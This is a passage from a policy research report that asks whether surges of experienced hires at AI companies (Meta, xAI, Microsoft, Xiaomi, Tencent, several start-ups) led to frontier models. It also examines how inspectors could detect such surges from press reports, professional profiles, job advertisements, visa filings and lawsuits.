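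By its own account, Microsoft came closer to the frontier in November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts the coding quality of its MAI Code 2 at 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's, for a fraction of the price. If outsiders confirm those figures, Microsoft will have taken 32 months to become competitive in coding. But the comparisons are Microsoft's own and cover only coding, so it is too early to call Microsoft AI a successful entrant.

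Meta's hiring surge was larger, and its result was much clearer. On 10 June 2025 the press reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting a team to build "superintelligence". That month Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, which supplies labelled data for training, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 June Zuckerberg named eleven more recruits in a memo to staff, which soon leaked. Seven came from OpenAI, and most of the others from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal put the total number of recruits at more than 50 when Meta paused hiring in August.

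Scher and colleagues estimate that fifty people are only about 1% of the top companies' technical staff, so the surge was noticeable mainly because of who they were and how much Meta offered them.

Meta released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, just under ten months after the first reports. Artificial Analysis, which Meta gave early access, independently scored it 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The firm's *Muse Spark* (2026) concludes that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in a single release. Epoch AI's index supports that conclusion, with Muse Spark at 154.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model then available, at 157.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

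### How much the new recruits changed at Meta

Meta is the closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it had tried and failed a year earlier. Fortune (2026) describes Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, as widely panned. *Life After Llama* reports that critics also alleged its training data contained answers to the benchmarks. A shortage of chips cannot explain the failure, because Zuckerberg had told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, as many as xAI used when it caught up.

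Hiring may not explain all of the large gain in scores between the two generations. Artificial Analysis had given the larger of the two released Llama 4 models 18 points, but that model answered immediately, whereas Muse Spark reasons before it answers. By 2026, most leading developers had gained a lot from that change. Meta's capital spending also nearly doubled in 2025, to about $72 billion. Fortune reports that the company spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the unit, so the new recruits had more resources than their predecessors.

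Meta wasn't starting from scratch, either. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had come close to the best models at the time, and many of the people who built it still worked for the company. The recruits probably made a large difference, since Meta had plenty of chips and engineers before they arrived and still produced a disappointing model. They may have helped as much by reorganising the work as by bringing knowledge from elsewhere. Meta says it rebuilt its methods from first principles.

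Its position since then has depended heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index during the spring, and the original Muse Spark fell to 43 on the new version, eight points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the updated model 51 points in July, level with GPT-5.4 and nine behind the leader. Artificial Analysis had already noted in April that Muse Spark was unremarkable at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

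Meta then improved quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that a preview of the model scored 62 in September, ranking third overall, although only Meta's partners could use it. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its largest model so far, which it had trained at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre.

Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44 points on the latest version of the firm's index. In late October, at least seven models scored higher on the index, the best of them by 14 points. The firm now bases 60% of its index on private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train on. Newer rivals and a greater emphasis on science may also have lowered Meta's rank. Meta's record is not a failure, but the claim that it caught up in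 ten months fits April 2026 better than the months since.

Meta is still recruiting from its rivals. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Meta's continued recruitment suggests that building competitive models takes more than one round of hiring.

### Chinese companies

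ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi have recruited well-known researchers, some from American laboratories and some from Chinese rivals. Only a few senior people at each company are publicly known, and there is little public information about the teams they brought or built, so it is hard to tell whether any of these companies had a hiring surge in the full sense.

ByteDance first recruited within China. Zhou Chang, who had led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left Alibaba in mid-2024 and joined ByteDance. Chinese media covered his departure that summer, and in November they reported that Alibaba had begun arbitration against him for breaking a non-compete agreement. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind with 17 years at Google, to lead basic research in its AI unit, Seed. Chinese media reported the move in February, within weeks of his arrival, and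 English-language newspapers reported it soon after.

Bloomberg reported on 12 September 2025 that Tencent had hired Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on agents. Tencent dismissed the story as a rumour, but on 17 December it announced that Yao was its chief AI scientist, in charge of its language models and the computing systems behind them.

Xiaomi's best-known recruit was Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model. Chinese financial media reported in December 2024 that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had offered her a salary usually given as ten million yuan (about $1.4 million), though some reports suggested tens of millions. The reports also described plans for a cluster of about 10,000 AI chips. Luo did not confirm that she had joined until November 2025.

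Press reports came early in all of these cases, but outsiders could not be sure they were right. Confirmation took another three months in Yao's case and eleven in Luo's. Both were well known in their field, so reporters had a reason to ask about them. An engineer with valuable experience but no public profile could probably have made the same move without any coverage.

Epoch AI collected 1,604 job postings from six major Chinese AI firms and found that the firms were following noticeably different strategies (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Such postings can help show what a company wants to build, but they don't identify the people it eventually hires or the employers they leave.

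We also can't easily tell when recruitment made these companies competitive, because both had models well before they hired the people described here. ByteDance has offered its Doubao chatbot since August 2023, and Tencent released its first Hunyuan model a month later. Neither was short of hardware. Omdia estimated that each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than any other company except Microsoft.

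Xiaomi comes closer to being a newcomer. In June 2026 its MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 53.8 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 61.4 for the leader and 53.2 for xAI's Grok 4.3, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a second-hand copy of the rankings. If a gap of about eight points counts as close, Xiaomi got close to the leader within 18 months of the first report about Luo. Her part in the result is uncertain, because she had publicly been at the company for only about seven of those months and Xiaomi had already released a smaller MiMo model in April 2025.

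None of the three companies was among the six with a model above 50 points in July, after the revision of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists the six as Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI, Z AI and Meta. Google was missing too, so a company could miss the 50-point mark without being far from the frontier. Still, the two Chinese companies on the list, Moonshot AI and Z AI, are not known for hiring large groups from established laboratories.

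DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that succeeded without such a surge. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad and that he relied largely on recent graduates of Chinese universities. DeepSeek's R1 model reached third place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, 21 months after its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, announced the effort. High-Flyer already owned about 10,000 Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek's young staff could learn by running their own experiments.

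### Comparing the times

The table counts months from the first widely noticed report of recruiting to the release of a competitive model, if there was one. The first three organisations were new companies, and the others already had chips and engineers.

| Organisation | First public report | Known recruits | Access to compute | First competitive model and independent result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
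| Anthropic | 29 December 2020 | About 7 to 15 from OpenAI | Rented from cloud providers | Claude: second on Chatbot Arena, May 2023 | 26 |
| Mistral | 13 June 2023 | Founders from DeepMind and Meta, and other Meta staff | Rented chips and a public supercomputer | Mistral Large: level with an older GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena (borderline) | 8 to 9 |
| xAI | 27 February 2023 | 11, mostly from Google and DeepMind | 24,000 rented chips, then 100,000 of its own | Grok 3: first on Chatbot Arena | 24 |
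| Microsoft AI | 19 March 2024 | Most of Inflection's 70 staff; about 24 from Google DeepMind | About 15,000 H100s for its first large model, and far more in its cloud | None confirmed; MAI-1-preview was thirteenth on LMArena | Over 32 so far |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 10 June 2025 | More than 50 by August 2025, many from OpenAI and Google | More than 100,000 H100s before the surge | Muse Spark: fourth on the Intelligence Index | 10 |
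| Xiaomi | December 2024 | Luo Fuli from DeepSeek | Plans for about 10,000 chips | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: eight points behind the leader in June 2026 (borderline) | At most 18 |
| ByteDance | Mid-2024 | Zhou Chang from Alibaba, Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind | About 230,000 Nvidia chips ordered in 2024 | Hard to date, since it already had models | Unclear |
| Tencent | 12 September 2025 | Yao Shunyu from OpenAI | About 230,000 Nvidia chips ordered in 2024 | Hard to date, since it already had models | Unclear |

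Excluding Mistral, whose model was borderline, the new companies took about two years. Meta took ten months because its recruits could start work on a large cluster almost immediately. A government that already had a large cluster and a national laboratory full of engineers would resemble Meta more than xAI, so inspectors who planned for two years of warning might get less than half that.

Small differences between the numbers mean little, partly because the first reports came at different stages. OpenAI announced the departures that led to Anthropic before the new company existed, whereas Mistral became widely known after it had begun work. Journalists first reported on Meta's effort in the middle of its recruiting. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta dates the start of its overhaul to fourteen months before October 2026, which is August 2025. Counting from then, Muse Spark took eight months,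 not ten.

The models also came out at different distances from the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, xAI's Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, while Muse Spark was about three points behind the leader. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) equates an average gap of eight points with a delay of about four months, so Muse Spark was perhaps a month or two behind. Mistral Large was further back, but it appeared when OpenAI and Anthropic had a much longer lead over everyone else. A single strict threshold would remove Mistral and probably Xiaomi from the list of successes and add a year to Anthropic's time.

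These cases show that a small, experienced group with enough chips can produce a competitive model in two years or less. They are much weaker evidence that the experience was responsible, because every organisation in the table gained money or computing power at around the same time as it gained people, and the effects are hard to separate with so few examples. Before its hiring surge, Meta had chips but no competitive model, while Microsoft had experienced recruits but gave them relatively few chips. This suggests that a company needs both experienced staff and chips, though DeepSeek complicates that reading because its staff acquired much of their experience on the job.

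The table also can't show how likely a hiring surge is to lead to a competitive model. Most of these organisations were included because they succeeded, and Microsoft largely because of its prominence. The table leaves out start-ups that recruited heavily but have produced little, such as AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion and, as FutureSearch notes, had released no public model by October 2026. Choosing successful cases also makes the times look shorter than a typical entrant's, because a company that will need four years may still look like a failure after two.

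## What public traces does a hiring surge leave?

Most experienced AI staff are less famous than the recruits reporters spotted at xAI and Meta. To notice when they change jobs, an analyst would have to combine several kinds of records, which differ greatly in how soon they appear and whom they leave out.

| Trace | When outsiders can see it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and announcements | From weeks before the move to months after it | Nearly everyone without a public reputation |
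| Professional profiles | Whenever the person updates them | People with no profile or an old one |
| Job advertisements | Usually before anyone joins | People whom the employer approaches directly |
| Author lists | With the paper, often after the model is finished | Uncredited staff, and everyone at companies that don't publish |
| US visa and labour filings | About six weeks to five months after the official decision, sometimes longer | US citizens, permanent residents and staff abroad |
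| Securities filings | Days to years after the event | Almost everyone below the top executives |
| Merger reviews | Months after the deal | People who receive individual job offers |
| Lawsuits | Weeks to months after the move | Anyone whose old employer does not object |

### News and announcements

Famous researchers often announce their own moves. On 18 June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's work on its Gemini models, wrote on X that he was leaving for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a day later that he was joining Anthropic, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Such researchers' moves become public almost immediately, and the press can report them beforehand, as it did when Musk began approaching researchers for xAI.

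The press covers far fewer moves by less prominent staff. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated census of public reports, lists 41 direct moves between seven leading laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, but the Wall Street Journal had counted more than 50 recruits at Meta's new unit by August 2025. The comparison is rough because some of those recruits came from companies outside the seven, but the census probably missed many moves.

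A second scan with the same tool, Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026), covers almost the same period but lists only 21 moves. Since two searches of the same press coverage can differ by a factor of two, neither is much use for judging whether hiring has sped up. Press reports can show who leads a new effort, but they are a poor way to measure its size.

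### Professional profiles

People list their employers, job titles and dates on LinkedIn and similar sites, and data companies gather these profiles into databases of hundreds of millions of careers. An analyst can follow one person from job to job or count how many people moved from one company to another, as The Information did when it counted former Google staff at xAI.

Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information from August 2026 to analyse 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies, leaving out managers, executives and interns (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

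Zeki also found that, of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Anyone looking for a secret project would be most interested in the other 40%, who went to less prominent employers, started companies or left no public trace of their next move.

These ratios depend heavily on whom the analyst counts. OODA Loop reported that SignalFire, a venture capital firm with its own database, put Anthropic's ratio at only 2.68 in 2025 and OpenAI's at 2.18. Zeki's figure for Anthropic is eight times as high. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) explains that the firm counts many kinds of engineers, including those who work on ordinary software and infrastructure, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An analyst who switched from one source to the other could easily mistake the change of definition for a hiring surge.

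SignalFire also compared retention only at AI laboratories that had consistent employment records from 2023 and 2024 and a verified LinkedIn page. Those criteria are sensible for studying retention, but they would exclude the new organisations an inspector most wants to find.

Academic studies use similar data over longer periods. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 535 million job records from 58 countries. It classes a job as AI-related if the job's title or description contains any of 213 terms, and it counts a move when someone's next job is at a different parent company. The 10% of firms that attracted the most AI staff received 55.8% of all moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

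However, about 27% of the most central firms in the US AI network dropped out of that group each year, compared with under 10% in the US network for other kinds of work. Other firms took their places, so it is fairly common for an employer to become much more attractive to AI staff within a year.

The study's method would give an inspector little early warning. The database ran to 2024, but Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 because its coverage of job changes worsened after that, perhaps partly because people are slow to update their profiles. They also dated each move only by year and included only publicly traded companies, which left out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identifies about 1.2 million AI workers in US job records and links two firms if one has hired an AI worker from the other at any time in a five-year window. That window is too long to reveal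 a surge lasting a few months.

Another problem with keywords is that many frontier laboratories call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", a title that contains no AI term. A keyword search will therefore class someone who trains frontier models as a non-AI worker unless that person adds a description.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements describe the work and can be the earliest trace of a hiring surge, because employers usually advertise a job before anyone fills it. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examined open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers in early March 2026.

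Job postings gave clues to the companies' plans for products, computing hardware and data. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, apparently portable and with a camera, and 21 for designing its own chips. Anthropic, which had no chip project, wanted engineers to oversee data centres that other firms would design and build, and lawyers to negotiate the contracts. It was also hiring people to build the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. xAI advertised 27 jobs in human data, which suggested that it preferred to label data in-house while its rivals used contractors.

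Job openings for chip designers and data-centre engineers would interest an inspector most, because they can reveal plans for a large cluster before there is a building for satellites to photograph.

The number of job advertisements is a poor guide to the number of people hired. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires, one or none. A raw count would also reflect sales hiring more than research hiring, since sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, while research made up only 12% and 7%.

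Some companies post far more advertisements than they have new jobs. Two journalists investigating Mindrift, which recruits people to check and correct AI models' answers, saved its advertisements every day. GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* reports that they found 5,770 advertisements with only 238 different titles. When they grouped advertisements with identical requirements and descriptions, 144 distinct jobs remained. Mindrift often removed advertisements and reposted them with little or no change, and the journalists concluded that the volume created an "illusion of scale".

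To count AI jobs across a whole country, an analyst also has to decide which advertisements are for AI work. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, built a text classifier for this purpose at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It labels each advertisement as either AI development or not AI development.

Experts at CSET first labelled 1,023 advertisements by hand and put 230 of them in the AI development group. They included every job that clearly contributed to the technical development of an AI system, whatever skills it required. If the contribution was doubtful, they included the job only when the advertisement clearly asked for technical AI skills. A project manager on a team that builds AI therefore counts, but someone who only uses AI tools does not.

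The researchers then wrote more than 60 rules of thumb. Some were based on wording, so the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted towards the AI label and the title "attorney" counted against it. Others used a language model's answer to a question about the job. Software combined the rules to label another 50,000 advertisements, which the researchers used to train the final classifier. This was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted clues to estimate a probability.

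They tested it on 108 advertisements, 45 of them for AI development. Its precision (the share of its picks that really were for AI development) was 86.0%, and its recall (the share of AI development advertisements that it found) was 95.6%. These rates imply 43 correct picks, seven false alarms and two misses. One table in CSET's brief gives the number of AI advertisements as 63, but only 45 fits the published rates. The nine errors had no common pattern. CSET blames mistakes mainly on messy data, such as advertisements with no job title or with stray web code in the text.

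The classifier may not be right 86% of the time on ordinary advertisements, because AI development is much rarer in them than in the test. It made up 42% of the test, but the classifier found it in only 0.8% of US advertisements in 2025, or 331,445. If the classifier wrongly picked one in 250 advertisements for other work, about half of those 331,445 would be mistakes.

CSET's older method, which used occupation alone, counted 80 million AI job advertisements since 2010, while the classifier, which uses the advertisements' text, found 1.6 million. But CSET's corresponding estimate of 519,000 AI developers in the United States is still about a hundred times Scher and colleagues' estimate of the technical staff at top AI companies. The classifier can separate AI developers from other workers, but it was not built to identify those with frontier experience.

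Advertisements also miss some of the most important recruits. Musk and Zuckerberg found their first researchers by approaching them personally.

### Papers, and researchers who stop publishing

Author lists are especially useful for China, where outsiders have few other ways to learn who works for a company. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only 31 people were credited on all seven papers, and they are a plausible list of the company's core team.

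Even a long author list can omit many people. According to Stanford HAI, the first DeepSeek paper named 86 authors and mentioned another 53 contributors without listing them as authors. Author lists also come late, as Mistral's did.

Inspectors could also look for researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In principle this would work even if the new employer revealed nothing, and several specialists in one field stopping at the same time would be more suspicious than one. But AI researchers now have many innocent reasons not to publish. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, writes that Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. An analyst would have to wait well over six months before treating a DeepMind researcher's silence as evidence of a move.

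*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university. So if a successful academic stops publishing, a well-paid company job is a much more likely explanation than a secret programme.

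### Visa and labour filings

US employers must file an application with the Department of Labor before hiring a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa. The department's Office of Foreign Labor Certification (OFLC) publishes data on the employer, the place and the job, which can expose details a company would prefer to keep private. The American Bazaar reported that in early 2025, filings by Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, showed salaries of $450,000 for three technical staff and $500,000 for a fourth.

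Salary may be the most useful item in these records, because the job categories are so broad. NFAP's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that "software developers" accounted for 59.7% of applications for new employment by Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple in the first three quarters of the 2025 fiscal year, and computer and information research scientists for only 6.0%. A salary of $450,000 might distinguish a frontier researcher from an ordinary programmer, which the job category alone will rarely do.

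Most recruits never appear in the data, because citizens and permanent residents need no visa and some foreign researchers come on other kinds of visas. Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc* lists one H-1B application by the company in 2024 and eleven in 2025, although the company already had a team of about 30 when it introduced itself in February 2025. The data can also overstate hiring. *Case Disclosure Data*, a page on an official archive of older filings, says that an application shows an interest in hiring but does not prove that anyone started work. It also says that the department typically certifies more than three times as many requests as there are H-1B visas issued.

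The delay between a decision on an application and its publication varies. OFLC released its data for the nine months to 30 June 2026 on 14 August, according to AILA's *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics* (2026). An application decided at the end of June therefore became public after about six weeks, and one decided at the start of April after four and a half months. The previous year, OFLC did not release the data to 30 September until December (OFLC (2025)).

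Visa filings can show a rapid increase, but its cause may be hard to identify. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, compared certified H-1B applications in the first quarter of 2026 with the same period in 2025. Anthropic's rose from roughly 10 to nearly 60, and OpenAI's more than tripled. Both companies were growing fast, so their hiring surely did increase. However, H-1B counts can include promotions and transfers as well as new employees. In September 2025 the US government also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications, which encouraged companies to use other visas or to hire people who already held an H-1B. Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed far fewer applications than before. A change in the number of applications could therefore reflect immigration policy as much as recruitment.

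### Securities filings, merger reviews and lawsuits

Securities filings reveal fundraising sooner than hiring. A private US company that sells shares normally has to notify the regulator within 15 days of the first sale, and the notice names its directors and executives. Outsiders learned of xAI's fundraising this way in December 2023. Listed companies must report the departure of certain top officers within four business days and describe their workforce once a year. Neither rule covers ordinary researchers, and SpaceX's prospectus did not count them separately.

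A merger review can expose a surge when one company hires most of another's staff. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in March 2024, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated. In September it concluded that the hiring, together with a licence to Inflection's technology, counted as a merger, but it cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. Such reviews are unusually reliable evidence because the authority can demand internal documents. However, this decision came almost six months after the hiring, and a merger authority would have nothing to review if a company made 20 separate job offers.

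Lawsuits can supply names, dates and private messages, though a complaint gives only one side's account. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, whom it accused of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI itself over an alleged campaign to poach its staff.

The number of lawsuits also depends on local law. Most agreements not to join a competitor are unenforceable in California, so an employer there usually needs some evidence that the employee took secrets in order to sue. Chinese employers can enforce such agreements, which is how Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance ended up in arbitration. A rise in disputes may therefore mean only that more moves took place where these agreements are enforceable.

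### What nuclear investigators found in trade records

Investigators have already searched public records on a large scale for hidden nuclear programmes. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot by two American non-profits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS). They used records of individual shipments, which name the sender and the recipient, to look for companies that secretly buy equipment for nuclear weapons.

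The basic method starts with known offenders, which in a C4ADS study of Pakistan were 55 organisations that the US or Japanese government had identified as buyers for the country's nuclear programme. Analysts found the foreign companies that supplied them, then looked for other Pakistani customers of the same suppliers. From about 36,000 shipments, they identified 3,080 new organisations of concern. That was too many to investigate one by one, so they ranked them by risk. During the research, the US government added at least six of the riskiest to its export control list.

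This method cannot find a buyer that has never dealt with a known offender's supplier. To find such buyers, NTI and C4ADS trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. They left out shipments by companies with reported links to weapons programmes, so the network learned only what ordinary trade looked like. They then ran it on all the records and investigated the shipments it reconstructed worst. This search produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows, and the US government acted against four of those companies while the research was under way. The other 46 may include both real offenders and innocent companies, and nobody knows how many offenders the model missed.

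A simpler model sped up routine checks by recognising known offenders even when shippers had misspelled or changed their names. In one case it flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments. Analysts reviewed the 46 in about an hour, judged two to be false positives, and finished a report on the most suspicious within two days of the goods reaching port.

The pilot suggests that inspectors should focus more on relationships than on official categories. Screening by product code found few new suspects because the codes were too broad, and the "software developers" category in visa filings is also too broad. An analyst of AI hiring could instead start with the known members of a strong team and trace their former colleagues and co-authors.

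Similar results would be harder to achieve by tracking people, however. Customs services record goods when they cross a border, but no authority publishes a record each time a researcher changes jobs within a country. The nuclear analysts also had dozens of known offenders to learn from. There is no list of known covert AI programmes, so analysts could train a model to recognise ordinary AI hiring but not how an illegal project's hiring differs from it.

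### Turning the records into a measure

To measure a surge, an analyst would first compile a list of experienced people. The analyst could start with the contributor lists of frontier models, then use professional profiles to add others who have held technical jobs at an established laboratory. The analyst would then record each person's employer every month and count how many people on the list had joined each organisation. Several sources may report the same move, so the analyst should count people rather than reports.

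The next step is to compare the arrivals with a normal number. Li and colleagues use a simple formula for flows between industries, and it works for single employers too:

score = (observed arrivals − expected arrivals) ÷ √(expected arrivals)

The square root allows for chance. If people arrive independently at a steady average rate, the actual number typically differs from the average by about the square root of the average, so a score of 1 is unremarkable.

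In this example, all the figures are invented. An analyst follows 2,000 experienced people. Over the past three years, 36 of them have joined Company A, an average of three per quarter. This quarter, 12 join. The score is (12 − 3) ÷ √3, or 5.2. If the arrivals were independent, the company would have 12 or more arrivals in a quarter by chance about once in 14,000 quarters.

Two complications can change the result a great deal. If twice as many people as usual changed jobs across the industry this quarter, the expected number of arrivals at Company A would be six. And if only half of the new recruits have updated their profiles, the analyst sees six arrivals out of 12.

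| Invented case | Expected | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A against its own past | 3 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Twice as many job changes across the industry | 6 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Half the profiles out of date, no correction | 3 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Half the profiles out of date, with correction | 1.5 | 6 | 3.7 |

In the last row, the analyst compares this quarter's profiles with earlier quarters' profiles at the same age, when half of those quarters' moves were also still missing. Without this correction, the most recent quarter will nearly always show too few moves. The correction requires dated copies of old profiles, which someone must have started saving years earlier.

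Even a corrected score will be too high, because recruits don't arrive independently. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that researchers who leave to start companies end up "bringing some of their friends with them." The analyst can allow for this by measuring how much the employer's numbers have varied in the past. If they have varied twice as much as the formula assumes, Company A's score falls from 5.2 to 2.6.

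Each employer also needs its own baseline. Twelve arrivals in a quarter might be routine at OpenAI, which according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026) is the origin and the destination of more moves than any other organisation in the field. A new organisation has no hiring history from which to calculate a baseline. In early 2023, xAI's expected number of arrivals was zero, so the formula would have required dividing by zero. For newcomers, the analyst could use the average for other start-ups of the same age, or investigate any unfamiliar organisation that attracts, say, five people from the list within three months.

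A covert programme might never appear as an employer in any of these records, so the analyst would have to count people who leave a known employer and do not reappear. If ten people on the list normally vanish each quarter and the number rises to 22 (again, invented figures), the score is 3.8, which would deserve attention. But if the analyst waits six months before treating someone as missing, the warning comes at least six months after the first departures. The 22 would also include people who had retired, fallen ill, taken a long break or quietly started a company.

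### Where the records are thinnest

An analyst abroad could fill in only part of this calculation for a Chinese organisation. LinkedIn closed its Chinese site in 2021, and in 2023 it closed the jobs app that had replaced it. Li and colleagues built their networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, but not China. CSET's classifier covers only US job advertisements, and US visa filings cover only jobs in the United States.

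This gap matters more each year because Western analysts have the poorest records for China, which now has more top AI researchers than any other country. The share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to a Carnegie China study summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

Chinese press reports, companies' job advertisements and author lists fill some of the gap. Career sites such as Maimai hold information like LinkedIn's, but foreigners would find it harder to collect. Foreign records are most helpful for people who have worked abroad. Johnston and Zegart found that 80 of DeepSeek's authors once had a US affiliation, and an American employer or university might notice when such a person leaves. It would have no reason to notice a graduate who goes straight from a Chinese university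 to a Chinese laboratory, and outsiders may not learn that person's name until a paper appears.

American records would reveal little about a secret US government project. It would mostly employ citizens, who need no visas, and it would have no shares to sell, and therefore no investor filings, and no reason to advertise jobs. Its recruits' old LinkedIn profiles might be the only public trace, and the only unusual thing about them would be that they were no longer updated.

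## How often would a hiring surge be a false alarm, and what would evidence about chips and power add?

Many start-ups have hired well-known researchers and raised huge sums without producing a competitive model. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six of them, which had together raised about $17 billion by October 2026. None had a model close to the frontier, and four had released no model. If hiring surges often fail to produce a frontier model, or have an innocent purpose, inspectors who reacted to every one would waste most of their effort.

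### Six start-ups that have not caught up

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a safe superintelligence with "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, the company raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. By October 2026, after 28 months, it had published no model, product or paper.

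SSI's silence is weak evidence of failure, because the founders never meant to release early products. Outsiders can't tell whether it has a strong model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that one of SSI's investors, Gavin Baker, expected a launch within days, and that some experts thought people close to Sutskever were already testing the model, but no launch followed. Inspectors would find it just as hard to tell whether a secret programme had a strong model.

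It is also doubtful that SSI had a hiring surge. It employs only about 50 people, and FutureSearch could publicly verify just two of them as former senior staff of the three biggest laboratories. Levy prefers a small team. When Nvidia invested, he wrote that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked [extremely skilled] team operates a big computer." SSI did not have a very large amount of compute before that investment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the company expects to multiply its compute tenfold within 12 months, so its most serious attempt may only be starting.

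Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab looked more like xAI at the start. Many of its first employees came from OpenAI, and it has raised more than $2 billion. It released Inkling, its first model for broad use, on 15 July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). That was 17 months after Murati introduced the company, well within the time xAI needed.

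But Inkling was not a competitive model. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gives it 41 points on the Intelligence Index. That was the best score for an open-weight model from an American laboratory, but FutureSearch estimates that it was roughly 20 points below the frontier. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to the public six days earlier (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Thinking Machines said in its announcement, quoted by The Decoder, that "Inkling is not the strongest overall model available today."

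A smaller version scored 40 two weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). FutureSearch found that by October, on a revised index, the two models scored 25 and 26, while the top five scored between 54 and 58. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* mentions a newer release, Inkling 2 Small, but a small model is unlikely to have closed the 28-point gap.

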